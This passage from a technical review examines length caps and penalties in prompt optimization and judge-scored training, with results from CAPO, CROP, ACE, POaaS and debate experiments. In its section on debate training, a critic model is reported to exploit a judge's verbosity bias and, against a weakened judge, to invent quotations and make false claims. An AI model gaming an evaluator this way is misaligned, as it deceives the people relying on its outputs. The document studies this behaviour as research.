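The selection gate filtered the search's results without changing the search itself. It took the three best candidates from each run and rejected any that violated a requirement more often, on balance, than the starting prompt did. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the starting prompt in all nine runs, losing the whole gain in exact match. On SQuAD 2.0 it kept an optimized prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was between 0.497 and 0.612.

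The rule allowed no increase in violations, which was too strict for the amount of noise in the test. In three HotpotQA runs, the starting prompt failed the comparison with its own earlier results because one or two answers had changed. A rule like this needs a tolerance at least as large as the difference between two runs of the same prompt.

The in-loop gate gave a score of zero during the search to any response that violated an applicable requirement. The program also returned the violation as feedback to the model proposing new prompts. This took another 27 runs.

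| HotpotQA, 200-token cap | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match without the gate | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match with the gate | 0.474 | 0.186 | 0.377 |
| Responses in the exact format without the gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Responses in the exact format with the gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |
| Responses with no readable record without the gate | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
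| Responses with no readable record with the gate | 19.0% | 0.6% | 10.1% |

GEPA and TextGrad found prompts that kept to the format much more often but lowered exact match by 6 and 14 points, respectively. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement. One TextGrad run nearly succeeded. It removed over 90% of new violations and scored 1.7 points higher than without the gate, but the lower end of its confidence interval was a loss of 1.3 points, just outside the permitted margin.

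Accuracy was still lower with the gate when the cap was raised to 1,024 tokens. GEPA's prompts scored 0.549 with the gate and 0.622 without it, and TextGrad's scored 0.428 with it and 0.549 without. The gated prompts made the model reason less often before writing the record, which may explain part of the loss.

MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs, so its low rate of unreadable responses is the starting prompt's rate. The model that proposed its prompts received the same feedback on violations, so missing feedback doesn't explain the failure. Han and Kim did not determine the cause.

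### When nearly every candidate scores zero

At the start of the gated search, almost all responses scored zero. With the starting prompt, 90.4% of HotpotQA responses and 99.5% of SQuAD 2.0 responses broke the strict format rule, usually because the model put code-formatting marks around an otherwise valid record. The prompt's gated validation score was about 0.05 on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0.

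A score this low gives an optimizer very little information. If one prompt answers 35% of questions correctly and another answers 70%, but both wrap every record in formatting marks, both score zero and the search has no basis for keeping the better one. Small tests make this worse, because a prompt with a true score of 5% gets zero on a batch of 25 questions more than a quarter of the time. Methods that predict good candidates from earlier scores, such as MIPROv2, would be especially affected, which may explain why MIPROv2 failed. Written feedback can help because it describes the fault even when the score doesn't change.

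A length cap can produce the same problem. Suppose a prompt's answers average 500 words with a standard deviation of 50, and any answer over 300 words scores zero. Practically every answer fails. A revision that cuts the average to 400 words halves the excess, but only about 2% of its answers pass. A search that tests each prompt on three questions, as Xiang and colleagues' does, would get three zeros about 93% of the time and would usually miss the improvement.

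The designer can avoid this by running the starting prompt before the search and counting how many responses pass. If few do, it is better to fix the starting prompt or the check before searching. In Han and Kim's study, removing the formatting marks before checking the record would have cut format violations on HotpotQA from about 90% of responses to about 8%. With a length cap, the designer can start with a loose limit and tighten it as answers get shorter, or subtract points in proportion to the excess. Under a proportional deduction, the revision from 500 words to 400 would lose half as many points as the original, so the score would reflect the improvement.

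### Word limits on debaters

Han and Kim's scores came from code, so they can't show what a cap does when a judge favours long text. The clearest early example of that comes from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, which tested whether a judge with less information could reach the truth by listening to better-informed models. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge that had not read the story picked one.

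In each round, a debater also wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, and a second model, prompted similarly to the judge, rated how persuasive each version was against a placeholder reply from the opponent. The highest-rated version went into the debate. This is a search over responses with a judge-like scorer, although the debater's prompt stays the same.

Debaters won more often when they used a method that rewrote their arguments after criticism, but the method also made the arguments much longer. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rewriting or the added length was responsible, so they ran a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters with longer targets earned higher Elo ratings, a measure of skill calculated from wins and losses.

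Their solution combined several ways to enforce a cap. The prompt asked for 100 words, and the program rejected arguments with fewer than 70 or more than 150. To leave enough to choose from, it generated three arguments for each one it needed, or 48 when selecting the best of 16. If too few fit the limits, it filled the gap with rejected arguments and truncated any that were too long. The lower limit also mattered because it narrowed the range of lengths the scorer could choose from.

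The limits also allowed a fair comparison between debate and consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Each of the two debaters could write 150 words per round, and the consultant could write 300. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. Both formats allowed 900 words over three rounds, so a longer transcript is unlikely to explain the difference.

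The cap did not remove length bias completely, since an argument of 150 words is more than twice as long as one of 70. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to 100 words, so length could have little effect on its scorer's choices, but other models' arguments varied more. Khan and colleagues did not repeat their main experiment without limits, so the results don't show how much the cap improved the judge's accuracy.

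Short arguments may also be harder for people to assess. In a survey of 16 of the study's human judges, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. The word limit protected against a weakness of the model judge that the human judges may not have had.

### Later debates under stronger optimization

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and later work has put judges under more optimization pressure. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win instead of only selecting their best arguments. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, returned to selection with newer models. On a set of programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic that argued against each solution reversed the loss of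 accuracy.

A critic also adds text, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether extra tokens alone could explain the benefit. They gave the model that wrote the solutions a reasoning budget equal in length to the longest exchange of criticism and rebuttal. Debate still gave better results on programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on formal mathematical proofs. The test covered only 28 questions. It controlled for how much text the models generated, whereas Khan and colleagues controlled how much the judge could read. A study of length bias may need both controls.

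The strongest recent evidence on word limits comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model both to solve mathematics problems, as the generator, and to argue that the solution was wrong, as the critic. A weaker judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers used an answer key to measure the results of these debates, but not to set the rewards.

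In early experiments without word limits, the critic's responses grew substantially, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. They then set limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in the critic's prompt and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess from its reward. This penalizes a large overrun more than a slight one, which a zero score would not do. The limit covered only the text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at length before writing a short critique. This arrangement could have avoided much of the truncation in Han and Kim's study, where the reasoning and the answer shared 200 tokens.

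With these limits, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stayed stable for much longer than when the model trained without a critic. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. These figures compare limited debate with no debate, so they don't isolate the effect of the word limit. The evidence for that effect is the researchers' account of their early runs.

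The three limits led to similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate. Shorter limits restrained it more, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to understand. They regard less restrictive ways to balance the debate as important future work.

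Limiting the critique's length did not stop the critic from misleading the judge in other ways. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations, make false claims about the solution, and use capital letters for emphasis.

Where the cap applies also matters. In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to divide its solution into numbered steps, each with a character limit, and subtracted points for violations. They hoped short steps would be easier for the judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

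## Penalties on the length of the prompt

CAPO, the optimizer by Zehle and colleagues, penalizes prompt length and scores answers by exact match, so its results show what a length penalty does when no judge rewards long text.

### How CAPO searches

CAPO maintains a population of ten prompts, each with an instruction and up to five worked examples. It begins with ten instructions and gives each a random number of examples. The model first tries to solve each example. If its answer is correct, CAPO copies the model's reasoning into the prompt. Otherwise the prompt shows only the correct answer.

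Each round produces four new prompts. In the crossover step for each one, the program picks two members of the population at random and asks a language model to merge their instructions. The new prompt takes a random selection of its parents' examples, as many as the parents had on average. In the mutation step, the language model rephrases the merged instruction. The program then adds an example, removes one or keeps the number the same, with equal probability, and shuffles the examples.

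The program selects ten prompts from the four new ones and the ten old ones. It divides 300 questions into ten blocks of 30 and tries every prompt on the first block. It drops any prompt that at least ten others beat by a statistically significant margin, then tries the remaining prompts on the next block. It stops when only ten prompts are left. If more than ten survive all the blocks, the program keeps those with the best average scores. Zehle and colleagues found that this early elimination saved 44% of the evaluations on average.

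The score in these comparisons is

f − λ × (tokens in the prompt / tokens in the longest initial prompt),

where f is the share of questions answered correctly. The default λ is 0.05. A prompt as long as the longest initial prompt therefore loses 0.05, or five percentage points, which is the value of 15 correct answers out of 300. A prompt half that length loses 2.5 points, and one twice that length loses 10.

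The penalty per token depends on the length of the longest initial prompt, so two runs with the same λ can penalize length quite differently. The penalty for another 100 tokens is half a point if that prompt has 1,000 tokens and a full point if it has 500.

The penalty matters most when two prompts are about equally accurate. CAPO compares prompts question by question with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is large relative to its variation. Suppose one prompt is longer by half the reference length, so it loses an extra 2.5 points, and in a block of 30 questions each prompt gets one question right that the other gets wrong. The test statistic is then about 0.5, which is too small to count against the longer prompt. If the same pattern continues for all 300 questions, the statistic reaches about 1.7 and passes CAPO's fairly lenient threshold, so useless length can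 still count against a prompt that survived the first blocks.

### What happened without the penalty

Zehle and colleagues switched off parts of CAPO in turn to see what each contributed. They ran the tests with Llama 3.3-70B on AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The figures below are averages over three runs, each limited to five million input tokens.

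| Task | Penalty | Accuracy | Words in the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | λ = 0.05 | 88.80% | 110 |
| AG News | None | 89.27% | 128 |
| GSM8K | λ = 0.05 | 73.73% | 481 |
| GSM8K | None | 74.93% | 297 |

The paper's ablation table swaps the headings of its two length columns. The lengths here come from the paper's detailed tables for each task, which agree with each other. They are in words, although the penalty counts tokens.

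Accuracy on both tasks was slightly higher without the penalty. The gaps are about two and six questions in a test of 500, and both are smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the penalty. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as λ increased. It was highest on both tasks at λ = 0.01, with 89.53% on AG News and 75.27% on GSM8K. At λ = 0.1, twice the default, it was 88.73% and 74.80%. A moderate penalty may reduce accuracy slightly, but these runs are too few to measure by how much.

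The penalty's effect on prompt length is harder to interpret. The penalty shortened the best AG News prompt, but the best GSM8K prompt was 184 words longer with the penalty than without it. However, Zehle and colleagues' plot of the whole population shows that average prompt length fell over time under larger penalties before levelling off.

Both results can be true because the table covers only the winning prompt from each run, while the curves average all ten prompts. Suppose a population has nine prompts of 150 words and one of 480, and the long one scores best even after the penalty. The average is 183 words, which is shorter than in a population where every prompt has 300 words, even though the winning prompt is longer.

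A long prompt can win on GSM8K because worked examples help there. When Zehle and colleagues removed all examples but kept the penalty, GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.73% to 59.20%, while AG News accuracy hardly changed. Examples accounted for 444 of the 481 words in the best GSM8K prompts. One example printed in the paper has about 130 words. If the longest initial prompt contained five like it, each would lower a prompt's score by just under one point, which is worthwhile when the examples together add more than 14 points. On AG News, where examples made little difference, the penalty did shorten the winning prompt.

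This explains why GSM8K prompts stayed long under the penalty, but not why they were longer than the prompts produced without it. The extra 184 words equal one or two examples, and with only three runs and a standard deviation of 113 words, chance may explain much of the gap. The budget may also have contributed. Shorter prompts use fewer tokens per round, so a run with a penalty can fit in more rounds and has more chances to find a useful example.

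A penalty also affects only the ranking of prompts that the search proposes. When Zehle and colleagues started CAPO from instructions that could suit almost any task, GSM8K accuracy rose to 82.93% with prompts of about 200 words. The default runs had therefore missed prompts that were both shorter and more accurate.

The way CAPO writes new prompts can lengthen them despite the length penalty. Although the penalty was active throughout, the best prompts in the runs without examples reached 74 words on AG News and 94 on GSM8K, while the initial instructions averaged 35 and 29. Zehle and colleagues traced this growth to the crossover step, in which the model sometimes merged two instructions by joining them end to end. A better merging instruction might have done more to keep these prompts short than a higher penalty weight λ.

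### Promptomatix and a coefficient that appears twice

A penalty of λ = 0.05 has a plain meaning in CAPO but can mean something else in another system. *Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce system that turns a short task description into a prompt. The system generates its own training examples and chooses a metric to suit the task. The main experiments used exact match, F1 and BERTScore (which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference) rather than a language-model judge.

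Murthy and colleagues tested four values of λ on 30 prompts from several kinds of task. The starting prompts had an average length of 11 (the unit isn't stated) and scored about 84.8.

| λ | Average length after optimization | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 89.08 |
| 0.005 | 16.5 | 88.96 |
| 0.010 | 16.5 | 88.96 |
| 0.050 | 11 | 84.83 |

Most of the improvement came from the first few added words. Increasing the length from 11 to 16.5 raised the score by 4.13 points, or 0.75 per unit of length. Increasing it further to 29 added only 0.12 points, or about 0.01 per unit. Any linear penalty between those two rates would select the middle length, so one would be easy to set here. At λ = 0.05, by contrast, the average length and score are those of the starting prompts, so the penalty cancelled the benefit of optimizing.

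The formula printed in the paper does not seem able to produce this pattern. It adds λe^(−λℓ) to the performance score, where ℓ is the prompt length. This term shrinks as the prompt grows, so it favours short prompts only if the program maximizes the total. The notation suggests that the program minimizes the total as a loss, in which case the term would favour long prompts.

Suppose the program does maximize the total and measures performance from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.005, cutting the length from 29 to 16.5 raises the bonus by about 0.0003 but lowers performance by 0.0012, so 29 gives the higher total. At λ = 0.01, the same cut raises the bonus by 0.0010, which nearly offsets the loss in performance. At λ = 0.05, 16.5 gives the highest total, because a further cut to 11 adds only 0.007 to the bonus and lowers performance by 0.041. If the program measures performance from 0 to 100, the bonus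 is far too small to matter at any of these values of λ.

These calculations use averages, whereas the system optimizes each prompt separately. When a shorter prompt performs as well as a longer one, even a tiny bonus can favor the shorter one. With some noise in the scores, this could explain the shorter prompts at the two small values of λ, but it can't explain the last row. At λ = 0.05 no prompt can receive a bonus above 0.05, and prompts with an average length of 16.5 already receive at least 0.022 on average. Returning to the starting prompts can therefore add at most 0.028 to the average bonus, which is less than the 0.041 lost in performance. A search that maximized the printed formula and had the 16.5-length prompts available would have kept them.

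The appendix to the paper gives a different formula, with a separate weight on the length term e^(−λℓ) and a third term for the share of distinct tokens. With a weight of 0.5 on the length term and zero on the third, this formula selects 29, 16.5, 16.5 and 11, as in the table. Any length weight from about 0.3 to 0.86 gives the same result. This agreement makes an error in the formula in the main text more likely than an error in the measurements, though it doesn't prove that the program used the appendix formula.

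The printed formula would be hard to tune even if it were correct. Its penalty for one more unit of length is λ²e^(−λℓ), so for very short prompts a tenfold increase in λ raises the penalty almost a hundredfold. For long prompts, the exponential makes the penalty negligible. At λ = 0.05, a 1,000-token prompt gets a bonus of about 10^(−23), and cutting it to 500 tokens still leaves the bonus near zero. The appendix formula has the same weakness with long prompts. CAPO's penalty per token is the same at every length, so it still applies to very long prompts.

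### The case that prompts are already too short

A length penalty makes sense if prompts tend to grow beyond their useful length. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that many optimizers instead tend to make prompts too short and generic, a fault they call brevity bias. They say repeated optimization drops the specific advice that made earlier versions useful. They cite a study of prompts for writing software tests, in which the search kept returning nearly identical instructions to test whether methods behave as expected.

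They also describe context collapse, in which a model that rewrites a long text in full suddenly reduces it to a brief summary. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that records useful strategies as it works. The task was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

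Dynamic Cheatsheet has no length penalty, so this case shows a danger of full rewriting, not of penalties. It is also a single case, and over the whole benchmark Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9%, compared with 42.4% for the agent alone. But a strong enough penalty could make a search accept such a collapse. With CAPO's formula and a reference length of 18,282 tokens, the long notes would score 61.7 at λ = 0.05 and the short notes about 57.1, so the search would keep the long notes. At λ = 0.1 the scores would be 56.7 and 57.0, so the search would choose the short notes. Both values of λ are within the range that Zehle and colleagues tested.

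Earlier evidence of prompt bloat, such as the fourteenfold growth that Singhal and colleagues measured under TextGrad, doesn't contradict this. Adding rules one at a time lengthens a prompt, whereas asking a model to rewrite the whole prompt can make it much shorter. Whether a prompt counts as long also depends on what it is compared with. GEPA's prompts were long compared with ESPO's, but Zhang and colleagues use GEPA as an example of a method that values brevity.

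The ACE system stores advice as separate numbered items. One model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into new items or changes to old ones. Ordinary code merges the changes and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text. On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and correct answers available during optimization, ACE averaged 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA. It still averaged 55.1% without the separate step for drawing lessons and without repeated passes over the training tasks.

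This accuracy came with much longer inputs. In a cost comparison that used a lighter version of ACE, each model call had about 24,900 input tokens, compared with 10,900 for GEPA. Services that store and reuse the unchanging part of a prompt charge less for it, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this lowered ACE's input cost by 82.6%. A shorter prompt also gets this discount, so it is still cheaper, but the difference in money is smaller than the difference in tokens. If λ represents cost, it should be based on the discounted price.

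AppWorld checks whether the agent completed its task, without a judge. Zhang and colleagues used a judge, GPT-4o-mini, for questions that the model had to translate into database queries. On those questions ACE scored 52.9 and GEPA 52.2, and GEPA did better on the harder ones. The advantage of long, detailed prompts is therefore much less clear in the one comparison with a judge, though this may be due to the kind of task, the judge, or both.

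Long prompts also preserve mistakes. When ACE learned from the test questions in FiNER, a task of labelling financial documents, without being given correct answers, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the unaided model's 70.7%. A search that relies on an unreliable judge could accumulate bad advice in the same way. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks don't need a long prompt, such as HotpotQA, where brief general instructions often work better, and simple games that a single rule can solve.

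### Long prompts on small models

The strongest evidence against long optimized prompts comes from tests on small models. In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three optimizers on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. The same model wrote the prompts and answered the questions. The accuracy figures below are averages over three reasoning benchmarks with exact-match scoring.

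| Method | Tokens added to the prompt (3B model) | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| POaaS | 48 | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| OPRO | 2,840 | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| PromptWizard | 3,520 | 48.8% | 54.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 4,180 | 59.8% | 66.1% |

All three optimizers made the prompts much longer and the answers less accurate. When GPT-5 judged whether answers were free of invented claims, the prompts from all three also scored slightly below the unoptimized prompts on both models.

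Length alone can't explain the losses, because EvoPrompt added the most tokens and lost the least accuracy. PromptWizard lost by far the most, and it also failed in some of Zehle and colleagues' tests on a much larger model. With Llama 3.3-70B it scored 23.3% on AG News, slightly worse than guessing among the four topics. A score that low may mean its prompts disrupted the answer format, a problem that a length penalty would not necessarily fix.

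The amount of added text also depends on the setup. In Zehle and colleagues' experiments, a version of EvoPrompt running on larger models produced prompts of only about 30 words. Shim and colleagues cite a later method also called EvoPrompt, so the two programs may differ. A small model asked to improve a prompt may also write long, repetitive instructions where a larger one would not.

POaaS, Shim and colleagues' system, makes small corrections to each user's question instead of searching for one long instruction. It can fix typing errors, rephrase unclear wording and add up to three short facts. It leaves good questions alone and rejects any edit that makes the text more than 2.4 times as long in characters. This is a hard cap, so the system's results don't show that a length penalty would work. POaaS also has an advantage over the other systems because its editing models were specially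 trained.

Brevity alone doesn't explain its success, either. On clean questions, the full system raised the 3B model's accuracy by 2.3 points, but by only 0.5 without the part that adds facts. Most of the improvement therefore depended on adding text to the prompt, though only a few dozen tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of detailed prompts varies with the model. With correct answers available, ACE raised accuracy on FiNER by more than 7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1, but by 2.4 points for Llama 3.3-70B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to weaker models drawing poorer lessons from their attempts. A weak model may also have trouble using a long prompt. Both studies usually had the same model write and use the prompt, so they can't separate these explanations. Giving a small model a long prompt written by a strong one, and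 then shortening the prompt in stages, would help separate them.

The two studies suggest different penalties for different models. An agent that runs on a large model and needs detailed knowledge of its tools may justify a prompt of thousands of tokens, so λ should be low. A small model may do better with a high λ or a firm cap. The unoptimized prompt is also worth testing in both cases, since the 3B and 8B models did better with it than with any of the three long prompts.

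### Prompt penalties with a judge

A penalty on prompt length only has to reflect what the extra tokens cost and how much a shorter prompt is worth to the people who maintain it. It doesn't have to cancel a verbosity bias, because the judge never reads the prompt.

With few test questions, a small penalty only breaks ties. Xiang and colleagues' search uses three questions, so if each question has one winner, the share of wins moves in steps of 33 points. A five-point penalty can't reverse a difference that large, so it only makes the search keep the shorter of two prompts that win equally often. With CAPO's 300 questions, one answer changes accuracy by a third of a point, so the same penalty can outweigh real differences in accuracy.

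The penalty also does very little to limit the length of the answers. Suppose the reference length is 1,000 tokens and the optimizer adds a ten-token instruction to explain every point in detail. At λ = 0.05, the penalty for this addition is 0.05 percentage points. If the longer answers are no better but the judge has the preference that Soumik measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they win 70% of comparisons instead of 50%, a gain of 20 points. The penalty could cancel that gain only at λ = 20, where a 50-token prompt would lose 100 points.

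## Penalties on the length of the response

A penalty on response length applies to the text that the judge reads, so unlike a penalty on prompt length, it can offset the judge's preference for longer responses. *CROP* reports detailed results for a prompt optimizer with such a penalty, but it scored answers by exact match, not with a judge. The evidence on response penalties used with a judge comes from model training and medical benchmarks.

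### One critic for errors, another for length

CROP revises prompts from a critic's comments, as TextGrad does, but adds a second critic. The first critic gets the response and the correct answer and suggests how to make the response more accurate. The second, which doesn't get the correct answer, suggests how to remove a few words of filler while keeping the reasoning. The program calls the second critic only when a response exceeds a preset length. It joins the two comments for each question and gives the optimizer the comments on a batch of 128 questions.

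The comments set no price on length. The coefficient λ matters only when the program chooses which prompt to keep. After each round it calculates

accuracy − λ × (average response length / average length of a step-by-step response)

and at the end it returns the prompt with the highest value. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 on validation questions and settled on 0.2. At that value, a prompt whose responses are as long as ordinary step-by-step responses loses 20 points of accuracy.

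Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the prompts, and two weaker models answered the questions. The questions came from GSM8K, from an object-counting task in which the model adds up the items of one kind in a list, and from LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives accuracy, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Model and task | Step by step | Step by step, "be concise" | CROP | Answer only |
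|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K | 95.3% (198) | 96.2% (about 120) | 93.4% (50) | 51.2% (9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, object counting | 96.0% (101) | 96.0% (59) | 94.8% (20) | 66.4% (9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LogiQA | 65.2% (541) | 65.1% (301) | 64.2% (181) | 60.4% (5) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 90.2% (123) | 90.4% (82) | 87.8% (21) | 54.9% (3) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, object counting | 92.1% (56) | 92.7% (47) | 90.1% (12) | 67.8% (4) |
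| Qwen 2.5 7B, LogiQA | 61.2% (287) | 61.1% (152) | 59.3% (84) | 54.0% (3) |

Compared with step-by-step prompting, CROP shortened responses by 67% to 83% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points. But adding "Be concise" to the step-by-step instruction shortened them by 17% to 47% and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Whether the search was worth running depends on λ, as the scores for Gemini on GSM8K show.

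| Prompt | Length relative to step by step | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1.00 | 90.3 | 75.3 |
| Step by step, "be concise" | 0.60 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| CROP | 0.25 | 92.1 | 88.4 |
| Answer only | 0.05 | 51.0 | 50.3 |

CROP's prompt is 2.8 points less accurate than the plain request, and its responses are shorter by 35% of the length of a step-by-step response, so it scores higher only when λ is above about 0.08. In the other five rows of results, the λ at which the two prompts score the same is between 0.03 and 0.08. On GSM8K, saving 100 tokens counts as much as about 4 points of accuracy when λ = 0.08, and about 10 points when λ = 0.2. Few people would give up 10 points of accuracy to save 100 tokens. Someone unsure which λ to use could keep both prompts, as MO-CAPO does with a cost measure that includes output tokens.

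On LogiQA with λ = 0.2, the published formula scores a prompt that forbids reasoning higher than CROP's prompt. The scores are 60.2 and 57.5 with Gemini answering, and 53.8 and 53.4 with Qwen. The search did not return an answer-only prompt, probably because its second critic suggests only small cuts and instructs the optimizer to keep the reasoning. If so, the wording of the feedback protected the reasoning, which the score alone would not have done.

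### The style the search settled on

On the two arithmetic tasks, the search found prompts that ask for a kind of shorthand. The GSM8K prompt tells the model to chain its calculations and leave out the labels. The object-counting prompt asks for a single sum on one line, without item names. For three apples and two pears, the response would be little more than "3 + 2 = 5". The researchers compare this to Chain-of-Draft, a hand-written prompting method that asks for terse notes.

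The LogiQA prompt still asks for a brief, ordinary explanation of why one option is right and the others are wrong. It shortened responses by the smallest percentage for both models, perhaps because a logical argument can't be written as compactly as a sum.

Exact match checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize working that is hard to read. A judge might mark down a bare line of numbers for explaining too little, and a student who wanted help with the problem would object for the same reason. Replacing exact match with a judge, while keeping the same length penalty, could therefore lead the search to a different style.

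Exact match also shortened some responses without a length penalty. TextGrad's prompt for object counting included an instruction to be concise because concise responses would be easier for the program to parse, and Gemini's responses fell from 101 tokens to about 25. Accuracy was 90.5%, lower than with CROP. On LogiQA, TextGrad wrote a five-step procedure that raised the average response length to 663 tokens and accuracy to 66.4%.

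### When the reasoning disappears

CROP's optimizer sometimes removed the reasoning altogether. In early runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the optimizer, and it wrote a prompt for object counting that told the model to answer without explanation. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the problem. But when the researchers gave the stronger optimizer a batch of only one question, the feedback on length again tended to crowd out the feedback on accuracy. The paper illustrates these failures with the prompts but gives no accuracy figures for them.

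The selection score makes the problem worse when batches are small. On a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1. At λ = 0.2, a correct nine-token answer to an object-counting question scores 0.98, and a correct answer with the usual 101 tokens of reasoning scores 0.80. An answer-only prompt gets about two questions in three right, so it will soon answer correctly in some round, and the program will then keep it because no prompt with longer responses can match that score. On a large batch, the same prompt would score about 0.65, below the 0.91 of CROP's prompt.

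With a judge, λ = 0.2 could instead be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in about 70% of Soumik's padded pairs, where the longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. The short answer therefore trails by about 0.40 in its share of wins. If 178 words counts as normal length, the penalty at λ = 0.2 makes up only 0.13 of that. The short answer comes out ahead only when λ is above about 0.63, which is outside the range the CROP researchers tried.

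### Shapes of penalty

A linear penalty lowers the score by the same amount for every token, including those that a good answer needs. Penalties with other shapes treat short answers differently, which matters most when a short answer is also bad. In the table, ℓ is the response length, T is a threshold or target, and w is the weight on a length reward.

| Shape | Effect on the score | What happens to a short, bad answer |
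|---|---|---|
| Linear | Subtracts λℓ | It loses less than a long, bad answer |
| Above a threshold | Subtracts λ × max(0, ℓ − T) | It loses nothing, and further cuts gain nothing |
| Two-sided | Adds w × exp(−\|T − ℓ\|/T) | It gains by moving closer to T, even with padding |
| Relative | Adds more for shorter answers within a group | It gets the largest addition if it is the shortest |
| Multiplied | Multiplies quality by a factor for length | It earns little, because its quality is low |

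With a linear penalty, the highest-scoring response to a question that no candidate can answer is to give up at once. This does no harm on that question, but the same prompt applies to every question, so an instruction to give up quickly will also cut short reasoning that would have succeeded.

A threshold T removes the reward for cutting a response below length T. Kenton and colleagues' word limit on their critic worked this way. The threshold changes the final length only if a linear penalty would have pushed it below T. In the earlier worked example, λ = 0.8 per hundred words gives answers of about 350 words with or without a threshold of 200, because the next word adds the same penalty in both cases. At λ = 2, the linear penalty gives 190 words, while a threshold of 300 keeps the length at 300.

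A length penalty can also depend on the quality of the response. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a training run in which a response lost reward for length only if its reward was no higher than its group's average. The deduction began at 32,768 tokens and rose to 0.25 over the next 16,384. A long response that beat the average kept its full reward, so the penalty created no incentive to replace a successful response with a shorter, failed one. Late in the run, the developers also added a small term that compared lengths within the group.

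*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shortens reasoning on tasks with checkable answers by multiplying the correctness score by a length factor instead of subtracting a length penalty. A wrong answer therefore gets zero, however short it is. A judge's score can be multiplied by a length factor too. A short answer that scores 2 out of 10 with a factor of 1 gets 2, while a long answer that scores 8 out of 10 with a factor of 0.6 gets 4.8.

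### A reward for hitting a target

Summaries have a natural target length, and falling short of it can be as bad as exceeding it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a small model to write summaries. In early trials, its summaries reached five times the target length. The researchers then added the two-sided reward from the table, with T measured in tokens. To score content, a larger model listed the main topics of the source documents and of the summary, and a program, rather than a judge, measured how closely the lists matched.

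The length reward is 1 at the target length, 0.61 at half the target, and 0.37 at twice the target. An empty summary also gets 0.37. At five times the target, the reward is 0.02. The curve is steep near the target but almost flat far from it, so cutting a summary from five times the target to four adds only 0.03.

To set the weights, Li and colleagues measured how much each reward varied on about 5% of the training set and divided each reward by its spread. They then doubled the weight on topics, so a typical difference in topic match counted twice as much as a typical difference in length.

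This shape is weak against a judge that favours length, because the length reward can subtract at most its own weight while the judge's bonus may keep growing. Suppose the search in the worked example adds the two-sided reward with a target of 300 words and a weight of 5 points. The total is 16.0 at 300 words, 15.0 at 500 and 15.5 at 1,000, but 20.0 at 2,000. An optimizer that makes small changes will stay at 300 words, but one that happens to propose a 2,000-word answer will keep it. A fixed maximum on the judge's score limits the problem because the bonus can't grow forever. A hard cap on length, set well above the target, would also prevent the problem.

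### Relative length control under a judge

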